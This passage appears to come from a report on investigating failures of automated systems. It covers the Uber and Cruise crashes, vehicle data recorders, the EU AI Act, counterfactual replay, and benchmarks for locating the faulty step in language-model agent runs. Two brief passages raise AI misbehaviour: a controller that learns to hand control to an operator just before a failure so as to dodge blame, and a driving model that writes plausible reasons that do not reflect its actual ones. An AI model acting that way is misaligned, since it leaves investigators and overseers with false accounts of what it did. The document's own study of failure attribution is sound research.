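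The log also let investigators distinguish between explanations that would have looked identical from outside. The car didn't brake for Herzberg until it was too late, which could have meant that the sensors missed her, that the software predicted she would stay out of the way, or that it predicted a collision and did nothing. The recorded classes and paths show that until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted she would stay out of the way. It then predicted a collision but held back from braking. An engineer would fix these two errors in different parts of the system.

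The operator's account was wrong too. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the drive. The tablet's log showed no alerts and no input from her at that time, and records from a streaming service showed a programme was playing on her phone.

The investigators depended heavily on Uber for this evidence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber supplied a data summary and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's separate control modules and found them consistent. But those modules did not store the software's object classifications or predicted paths, so their data could confirm the car's speed but not how the software had interpreted Herzberg.

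### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In a second case, a car's control system misinterpreted a collision that had already taken place. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the collision from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi had nobody on board. As the pedestrian crossed its lane on a crosswalk, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane, but then stopped in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's predicted paths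 for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
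| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts pulling over with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The mistake about the side impact also came from lost tracking. In a passage that The Autopian quotes, Exponent explains that the collision detection system used position data that no longer matched the pedestrian's location, so it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software responded to a side impact by pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

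Koopman notes that a side camera could see the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have gone as far as 100 feet.

In both crashes, the software lost its tracking history of a person. In Tempe a rule discarded the history, and in San Francisco the tracking failed during a violent and unusual event. The first error in San Francisco can be placed at prediction, though part of the problem arose at observation because the car's body blocked the lidar's view close to the bumper. The objective was a second source of error, because it favoured clearing the road over waiting. Remote staff connected within five seconds of impact but could only watch, because the car had started moving again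 a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Cruise said in a statement that the first impact was unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. Braking that quickly would be hard for a person, who would have had less than a second, but companies promise it when they advertise a computer's fast reactions.

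### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise had the records it needed, and by the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings that day with regulators and other officials, Cruise staff played or tried to play a full video, which they planned to show without explaining it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

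According to Koopman, Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, both left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The 30-day report, on 2 November, was the first to mention the dragging. According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall five days later because its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

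In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report. It was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which Claims Journal (2024) reported would last three years.

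The two findings differ partly because Quinn Emanuel's conclusion rested mainly on the briefings, while the charge concerned a written record. They also show the limits of an investigation that a company pays for. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's published report is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

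In Tempe, an independent agency questioned the operator, requested the data and published a timeline. The public learned about Cruise's software in San Francisco mainly through reports that the company commissioned. A complete log would not have changed that by itself, because someone outside the company also has to obtain the log and know what to look for.

### If a single network had been driving

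Some driving systems have no separate steps for detection, classification and prediction. In the simplest case, one network receives camera images and outputs a steering angle. Suppose such a network, with a second output for braking, had driven the car in Tempe, and the company had saved the images, the commands and the exact version of the network.

An investigator could feed the same images back into the network and check that it gave the same commands. This would rule out some faults in the brakes or the wiring. But the log would contain no labels such as "bicycle" or "standing still", because the network would not have had to produce them. The investigator could establish that the network failed to brake for Herzberg, but would still have to work out why.

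The methods from the Atari and Sokoban research could help. An investigator could edit the images to remove the bicycle, brighten the road or add a crosswalk, and see whether the network braked. If it braked without the bicycle, the bicycle had probably kept it from braking. The investigator could also use probes and edit the activations to test whether the braking depended on information about a person ahead. These tests take more work than reading a log, and it would still be hard to distinguish a network that missed Herzberg from one that detected her and predicted she would stop.

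Companies can have a network also output intermediate results, such as a list of nearby objects. This list is useful evidence of what the network could detect, but it explains the steering only if the steering depends on it, as it did in Uber's software.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

Newer models can also give reasons in words. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) generates a short explanation of which manoeuvre the scene calls for and why, along with a path for the car. Its developers reported that it planned up to 12 percent better in difficult cases than a version that generated only a path. They also used reinforcement learning to reward text that matched the planned driving, which improved the match by 37 percent on their measure.

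A better match between the text and the car's actions makes the text more useful to a passenger or an operator, who can at least expect the car to slow down when the text indicates it will. The match is weaker evidence that the text is faithful to the model's actual reasons, because a model could learn to write a sensible reason for a path it chose on other grounds, and training that rewards agreement would reward both cases. The improvement in planning suggests that the written reasons influence the path, but it could also come from what the model learned while training on them.

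Investigators could test whether the written reason affects the planned path by changing the reason and keeping the images the same. If the text changed from "the cyclist is crossing" to "the lane is clear" and the path stayed the same, the text probably had little effect on it. Later research has examined the same problem in the written reasoning of language-model agents.

Official investigations of end-to-end driving systems still start from what the car did. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into opposing lanes. Tesla describes the system as an end-to-end neural network. Investigators can find a dangerous pattern in such reports without learning where in the system it originated.

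### Recorders in cars

UN Regulation 157 is an international standard for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a lane and the driver must be ready to take over. It requires a data recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The recorder logs the times of events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a serious failure.

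This mainly records who or what was driving. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the system was on and that the operator took control 0.02 seconds before impact. It would not have shown the software's changing classifications or predicted paths, so investigators would have had good evidence against the operator but almost none about the software.

The regulation wouldn't have covered either crash. UNECE, the UN body responsible for it, says in its introduction that the system is limited to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version also set a maximum speed of 60 km/h. Later amendments covered higher speeds and lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafting group discussed extra recorder entries for lane changes.

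Investigators also need to be able to retrieve the data. OICA, the international carmakers' association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation had no common rules on making data available, accessing it or retrieving it. Some countries wanted extra entries, such as the car's location. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the recorder keeps it.

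Work on a broader recorder was under way by 2025. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes a UN working group that was choosing the data needed to monitor automated vehicles and investigate incidents, for a new regulation on automated driving systems. For investigators to analyze future crashes as they did the one in Tempe, the recorder would have to save the classes a system assigns to objects and the paths it predicts for them, or the nearest equivalent that a system built as a single network can provide.

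### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act sets wider duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A provider is an organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses it.

| Articles | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12, 19 and 26 | The system must log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. |
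| 13 | Providers must tell deployers about the system's performance, limits and known risks, how to oversee it and how to interpret its logs. |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, and override or stop it. |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. |
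| 86 | People whom certain decisions significantly affect can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later analysis of an incident's causes. Even a routine update could be such a change for a controller that retrains every day, as BCOOLER did.

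An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

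These articles largely don't apply to cars. The Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law and requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. A separate EU regulation from 2022 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It leaves automated vehicles that still have a driver to UN Regulation 157.

A learned controller that serves as a safety component in a power grid would be subject to the Act's requirements for logging, oversight and incident reporting. But Article 86 exempts critical infrastructure, so a household that lost electricity because of the controller could not use that article to demand an explanation.

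## Replaying a failed run to find the decision that caused it

After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated the collision with its own emergency braking switched on, to see whether the car would have missed Herzberg. Investigators can test a single decision in the same way, using a counterfactual replay. They change one action in the recorded run, keep everything that action could not have affected, and work out whether the failure still happens, which shows whether the action was decisive.

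Investigators need to change an action and not just the situation. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that crashes on a highway. The car would have been safe in the left lane, but another vehicle was already there, so no action by the car could have put it in that lane.

### The fault in the cooling plant

In the recorded run of the invented plant, the water went over its limit of 12 degrees in the fifth hour. Suppose the plant has only two chillers. Both were running from the third hour on, so an investigator can add cooling only in the first two hours. The heat load comes from the building and doesn't depend on the chillers, so it stays at 4, 4, 7, 7 and 7 over the five hours.

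How to handle the later actions is less obvious. The investigator can keep them as logged or let the policy choose again at the new temperatures.

| Replay | Chillers in hours 1 to 5 | Temperature at end of each hour |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| Second chiller in hour 1, later actions as logged | 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Second chiller in hour 2, later actions as logged | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
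| Second chiller in hour 1, policy chooses again | 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 |
| Second chiller in hour 2, policy chooses again | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 9, 7, 11, 12, 13 |

If the later actions stay as logged, an extra chiller in either hour prevents the breach, so both hours are decisive. An investigator who has to name one needs a convention. One option is to blame the earliest decisive step, which is hour 1, but the water was then at 8 degrees and the load was low, so the operator had no sign of trouble. The investigator could instead blame hour 2, the last chance to prevent the breach. This is more useful to an operator who wants to know how long there was to step in. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible decisive steps and asks for a set of them, with a reason for each, instead of a single step.

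If the investigator corrects either hour and lets the policy choose the actions that follow, the breach still occurs. Both corrections bring the water to 7 degrees just before the load rises. Because the water is below 10 degrees, the policy's rule then runs one chiller, and the temperature jumps to 11. Two hours of full cooling can't stop it from reaching 13. The fault lies in the rule, because it leads to a breach after either correction.

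A short calculation shows when the rule is safe. Write T for the temperature at the start of an hour and L for the load. The temperature at the end of the hour is

- below 10 degrees, with one chiller: T + L − 3, which is less than L + 7
- from 10 to 12 degrees, with two chillers: T + L − 6, which is at most L + 6

If the load never exceeds 5, the first result is below 12 and the second is at most 11, so water that starts within the limit stays within it. At a load of 7, one hour with a single chiller can take the water to almost 14 degrees.

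A developer can also replay the run with a different rule. If the second chiller starts at 9 or 8 degrees instead of 10, the water still reaches 13. Starting it at 7 degrees keeps the water at or below 10 for all five hours. But even two chillers can't keep up with a load of 7, and the water would go over the limit three hours later, so the owner may need a third chiller as well as a better rule.

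### Keeping the luck of the recorded run

Chance plays no part in the invented plant, but it does in a hospital. If a simulated patient recovers under a different treatment, the cause could be the treatment or better luck. Simulating the same patient many times would show how often the other treatment works, but not what it would have done in this case.

A structural causal model separates the two by treating the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a random factor u:

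sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

The random factor u stands for everything chance contributed at that step. To replay a step, an investigator infers u from what happened, changes the action, and calculates the new result with the same u.

A failed run is easy to replay if the log contains the random factors, such as the weather. If the log contains only the results, the investigator has to infer those factors, and the answer then depends on the model used. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with an example in which an action has four possible outcomes and outcome 2 occurred.

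| Outcome | Probability with the recorded action | Probability with another action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 determines the outcome, and each outcome is assigned an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then outcome 2 means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the other action, the same number would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the number was still in that range, but the other action would have produced outcome 4.

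Both models match the table exactly, so no amount of data could show which is right. But the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3 under one model and outcome 4 under the other.

Oberst and Sontag rule out some of the stranger answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The replay may move from the recorded outcome to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than it does the recorded outcome's. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, which was recorded, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The result could therefore stay at 2 or change to 4, but not to 3.

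Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It gives each outcome j a random number gⱼ and picks the outcome with the highest total:

outcome = the j with the highest log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the outcome's probability, and gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The investigator draws many sets of gⱼ values and keeps the sets that produce the recorded outcome. Adding the kept values to the log probabilities for the other action gives the counterfactual results. In the example, the outcome stays at 2 in about 77 percent of the kept sets and changes to 4 in 23 percent. Without the information from the recorded run, outcome 4 would have a probability of 50 percent.

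### Patients who would supposedly have lived

Oberst and Sontag tried this on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs and offers three treatments. A patient goes home once all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more signs are abnormal at once.

The researchers recorded 1,000 patients under a treatment policy that had access to all the information. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and used the remaining data to train a model of the patients and a new policy. Standard ways of estimating the new policy's performance from the records suggested it was better than the old one, but it was much worse when they ran it in the simulator.

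The average of the counterfactual replays was just as optimistic, but the replays also gave a result for each patient. About 10 percent of the patients had died under the old policy but, according to the replays, would most likely have lived under the new one. The researchers looked at one of these cases in full and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it couldn't represent glucose.

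The replay led to the wrong conclusion because the model lacked the variable that mattered, but it showed experts which records to examine. An investigator who accepted the conclusion would have blamed the old policy for deaths that the new policy might not have prevented.

### A range instead of one answer

Gumbel-max is one of many possible models. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) trains alternatives that, on the same sepsis simulator, give less variable estimates of a treatment's effect. Lower variability is convenient, but it isn't evidence that a model describes chance correctly.

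Investigators can instead calculate the range of answers across all compatible models. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for the lower and upper bounds. In one small example, two outcomes have ordinary probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. In the replay, these become 35 and 65 percent under Gumbel-max, but across all compatible models either probability could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

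That range is too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires, among other things, that an outcome that was possible in the recorded run but didn't happen not become more likely in the replay. This rules out the 65 percent, and in the example the two assumptions together fix the answer at 40 and 60.

In larger tests, the ranges were on average 0.08 wide in a grid world with little randomness, 0.14 in the sepsis simulator and 0.55 in a grid world with much more randomness. With a range of 0.55, an investigator might have to report that a correction would have had between a 20 and a 75 percent chance of working. A range that wide is a poor basis for blaming anyone, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a single number that depends on an untested model.

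The method requires the true probability of each result, which investigators usually have to estimate from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) allows for both errors in these estimates and uncertainty about the causal model.

### Which decisions matter over many runs

A replay is about one run, but developers also want to know which decisions matter in general. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapt a method that programmers use to find bugs. It runs many tests and scores each line of code by how closely its use goes with failure. One of the formulas, called Ochiai, is

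score = failed tests that ran the line / √(all failed tests × all tests that ran the line)

Suppose 10 of 100 tests fail. A line that ran in 8 failed tests and 2 successful ones scores 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. A line that ran in every test scores about 0.32.

Pouget and colleagues apply this to a policy by running it many times and, in randomly chosen states, replacing its action with a simple default, usually a repeat of the previous action. A decision is important if replacing it tends to turn success into failure. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, this method uses the outcomes of the runs, so it can reveal important decisions that the agent undervalues.

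The researchers tested the ranking by keeping the policy's actions only in the top-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. The table shows how much of the policy they had to keep to recover 90 percent of its original performance.

| Task | States kept, this ranking | States kept, random ranking | Steps that still used the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 31% | 65% | 22% |
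| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Grid world | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| Phoenix, a shooting game | 30% | 92% | 97% |

For pole balancing and Pong, the default could replace most of the policy's decisions. In Phoenix, the top 30 percent of states came up so often that the policy still chose nearly every action. The method never reached the target in six of the 23 Atari games. It also used the best result from four scoring formulas at each point, so the comparison with a single random ranking somewhat favors it. A later method, *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023), ranks groups of states instead of single ones.

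A decision ranked as important is not necessarily a bad one. When Pouget and colleagues compared a good pole-balancing policy with a poor one, the two took the same action in 80 percent of the states ranked in the top tenth by importance. Most of their differences were in lower-ranked states. An investigator who checked only the most important decisions could therefore miss why a policy performs badly. The ranking is better for deciding which states to cover in tests and operator training.

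### Searching for actions that avoid the failure

Sometimes changing a single action would not have prevented the failure. ACTER searches for a sequence of actions that would have, while keeping the random events of the recorded run the same. It starts with slightly altered copies of the recorded actions, then repeatedly combines and changes them. It accepts only sequences that avoid the failure, and favours those that change few actions, change them only slightly, change recent actions rather than older ones, and still work when the random events are different.

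These preferences amount to a convention for assigning blame. At the invented plant, if the actions in hours 3 to 5 stay as logged, the preference for recent changes leads the search to hour 2. The search also covers only a set number of recent actions. If it covered just the last three hours, it would find nothing, because both chillers were already running.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes in a highway simulator, letting it change up to five actions before each crash. It found a way to avoid 89 percent of them. Changing one action where the agent was least certain avoided 53 percent, and changing one where the choice of action mattered most, as measured by HIGHLIGHTS, avoided 23 percent. ACTER did better partly because it could change several actions.

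When the researchers varied the behaviour of the other cars, ACTER's sequences scored 0.85 on average for avoiding the crash. In a second simulator, where the agent grows a tomato plant, ACTER found a way to prevent each of the 62 failures. But its corrections scored 0.0 for still working in different weather, as did those from every other method that found a solution. Taken at face value, this means the corrections worked only in the weather that had occurred, so a farmer couldn't safely use them as general advice.

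The researchers then gave 60 online participants explanations of ten highway crashes. One group learned which action to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations.

| Result | Told what to do instead | Told only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
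| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The fuller explanations made no significant difference to performance, but participants who received them were more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.034). Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. The study tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new crashes. But investigators would normally have a replay of the crash they were studying, so the replay might help them more.

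### When several agents share the outcome

Correcting one decision can change what other people and systems do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated case in which an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. The treatment failed, but the paper estimates an 82 percent chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had rejected one recommendation and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure instead of using mechanical ventilation.

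They divide this effect between the change in the patient's condition and the different decisions the clinician and the AI system would have made afterwards. The same calculation explains why a single correction fails at the cooling plant. The extra chiller in hour 1 lowers the final temperature by 3 degrees, but the policy responds by running one chiller instead of two in hour 3, which raises it by 3 degrees and makes the total effect zero.

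In the sepsis case, 54.4 percent of the effect came through the patient's condition and 45.6 percent through later decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the 45.6 percent between the clinician and the AI system. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have known how the AI system would respond should not be blamed for the AI system's share, which would leave the clinician with 73.5 percent of the blame. The figure depends on an untestable causal assumption, and deciding what a clinician should have foreseen is a legal or moral judgement that can't be calculated.

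*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose the controller and the operator at the plant can each start the second chiller, but each can also switch it off. Then neither could have guaranteed that the water stayed cool, so neither is responsible. If neither could switch it off, both would be responsible. Investigators therefore also need a record of who could override whom.

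*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also considers what each agent was able to do, and asks how agents would choose their strategies if they knew how responsibility would be assigned. This matters to companies that train controllers to avoid blame, because a controller could learn to hand over control to the operator just before a failure.

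### What to save and what to simulate

At the invented plant, the starting temperature, the five loads, the logged actions and the rule are enough for a replay. For a real controller, engineers need to save the full state of the system at each step, including anything the controller keeps in memory, and the exact version of the policy. They also need the actions as sent and as carried out, the outside conditions, and any random numbers the software used. Without the policy, an investigator can correct an action and replay the later ones as logged, but can't find out whether the policy would have undone the correction.

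A replay also needs a simulator, or a model that can predict the results of actions the system didn't take. Before changing any action, investigators should run the recorded ones through it and check that the failure happens again. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether a later success comes from the changed action or from an error in the simulator.

A model that ignored the proposed action, as BCOOLER's early networks did, could still pass that check by reproducing the recorded run. It would then predict the same outcome whatever correction investigators tried, making a preventable failure look unavoidable. Investigators would therefore also need to run sensitivity tests on their simulator, like those at the Trane sites.

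People's reactions are harder to simulate. Volvo's simulations left out the possibility that Herzberg would have stopped or run if the car had started braking earlier. Repeating a language-model agent's step can give a different result even without any correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step under the same policy and compares how often the run fails.

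## Finding the faulty step in the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent's log is mostly ordinary text, so researchers have tried giving the log to another language model and asking it where the run went wrong. This takes less work than finding the decisive step in a cooling plant's log, which requires a simulator or a model of the plant.

### A policy that reads and writes text

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define such an agent as a stochastic policy. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The policy acts on the history of the run so far:

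hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

Here x is the task, each a is an action, such as a command or a message, and each o is the response. The model samples each piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different actions. Some systems divide a task among several agents that take turns. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each agent as a separate policy that sees the task, the current state and part of the earlier conversation.

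An agent fixing a bug in a program may write that the fault is probably in the code that reads dates, search for that code, receive a list of files and open one. The log records all of these steps, so the run is much easier to follow than a decision by BCOOLER, whose log entry would contain 50 sensor readings and a 12-part action but no explanation. However, the agent's remark about dates is part of the policy's output, and it may or may not describe what led to the search.

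The other difficulty is the length of the records. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), or roughly 200,000 words.

### Who&When

Who&When is the standard test of whether a model can find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which is built from 184 failed runs. The tasks are questions that require looking things up on the web or in files. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents. The Magentic-One runs are much longer, with up to 130 steps compared with at most 10 in the others.

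The task in the benchmark is to identify the earliest decisive step and the agent that took it, assuming that the agents would have done everything properly after that step was corrected.

Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, without replaying the runs. Each read a third of the logs and marked which agent made the mistake, at which step, and why. They discussed the cases they were unsure of until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. Sometimes they had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether it had overlooked the information or the information was missing. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

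Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of asking a language model, which they call a judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

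These are the results for GPT-4o when it did not know the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

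A run has more steps than agents, so some gap between the columns is natural. But on the generated teams, every method found the faulty step less often than random guessing would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole conversation to compare the agents, but has trouble locating an exact point in a long text. On Magentic-One, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the right one 43 percent of the time. In the longest logs, with 93 or more steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

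Reading a Magentic-One run all at once took about 17,000 tokens, and reading it step by step took about 88,000. Using the first method to choose an agent and the second to search that agent's steps raised step accuracy to 12.3 percent and used 149,000 tokens. The judges were more useful for the whole set of runs than for any single run. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of Magentic-One's failures, so a developer would at least know where to start.

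### Following an error through the run

A long run usually contains many mistakes that do no lasting harm. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Of the 331 that were not a run's critical error, the agent later repaired 62 percent. Another 7 percent, such as a miscount that no later step used, were never repaired but had no effect. A judge that stops at the first mistake will therefore often stop before reaching the critical error.

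TrajDebug looks for steps that contradict the task, an earlier result or the step's own text, and requires a quotation for both sides of the contradiction. It then checks whether the agent corrected each error, how long that took, and whether the error affected the final result. It keeps as candidates only the errors that affected the final result or used up more than half the run.

Qi and colleagues tested the error-tracing method on 486 newly annotated runs. It found the exact faulty step in 52.8 percent of the 400 customer-service and similar tool-using runs, which averaged 29 steps, but in only 24.4 percent of the 86 programming runs, which averaged 120. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that only read the log, scored 52.5 and 17.4 percent, so tracing helped mainly on the longer programming runs.

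*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which earlier results each step used. In one Who&When run, the system had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and counted the film below it. DeFA followed the wrong count back from step 19 to step 16 and stopped there, because the table from step 12 was right.

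Among these methods, DeFA scores highest on the full Who&When set. Using the model GLM-5.2, it identifies the faulty agent in 72.3 percent of runs and the exact step in 52.7 percent. When the same model read each run all at once, it scored 62.5 and 17.9 percent. But 46.7 percent of its answers were within one step of the labeled step, compared with 57.1 percent for DeFA. Much of DeFA's improvement on the exact step may therefore come from choosing correctly between neighboring steps, and less of it from understanding the failure better.

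*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this reading. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, raised Sonnet 4's accuracy on the generated teams from 20.6 to 48.4 percent. The paper's full method, in which a model builds a map of the run and then navigates it, reached 55.2 percent there with Opus 5. The method did worse on the long runs of Magentic-One, a carefully designed system, where it reached 29.3 percent, no better than two earlier methods.

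*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it reads the logs of failed runs. These activations come from the model reading the logs, so they can't show what happened inside the agents that failed. The paper reports gains of 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points over the strongest method it compared on the two parts of Who&When.

### How far to trust the scores

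Some of these accuracy figures should be compared with a simple baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores each step by its error messages, its repetition of the previous step and its drift from the task, without a language-model judge. This method found the exact step in 17.2 percent of the Magentic-One runs, the same as a GPT-4o judge, and named the right agent more often. On the generated teams, the judge found the exact step more often, in 30.2 percent of runs against 12.7 percent.

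A successor, Who&When Pro, has more than 12,000 runs. Its developers produced them by planting an error at a known step, which avoids the slow labelling. On 300 of these runs, DeFA identified the exact step 80.3 percent of the time. But planting an error can leave traces. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time found the planted error in 95 to 100 percent of runs from the two agent systems that record reasoning. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time. A high score on such runs is therefore weak evidence that a method can find mistakes that agents make on their own.

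### Reading the log again

Raj and colleagues think that judges accept a plausible explanation too early and leave much of a long record unread. They point out that outside investigators had to go over agents' records repeatedly to reconstruct a security incident in 2026.

In their method, Continual Search, the judge gives a diagnosis and is then prompted three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined. The comparison judges were only asked to reconsider. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The 50 long runs are the ones mentioned earlier, and TRAIL is a set of 148 runs with a median length of 100,000 tokens.

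| Runs and judge | One reading | Reconsider three times | Search three more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 long runs, Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| 50 long runs, GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
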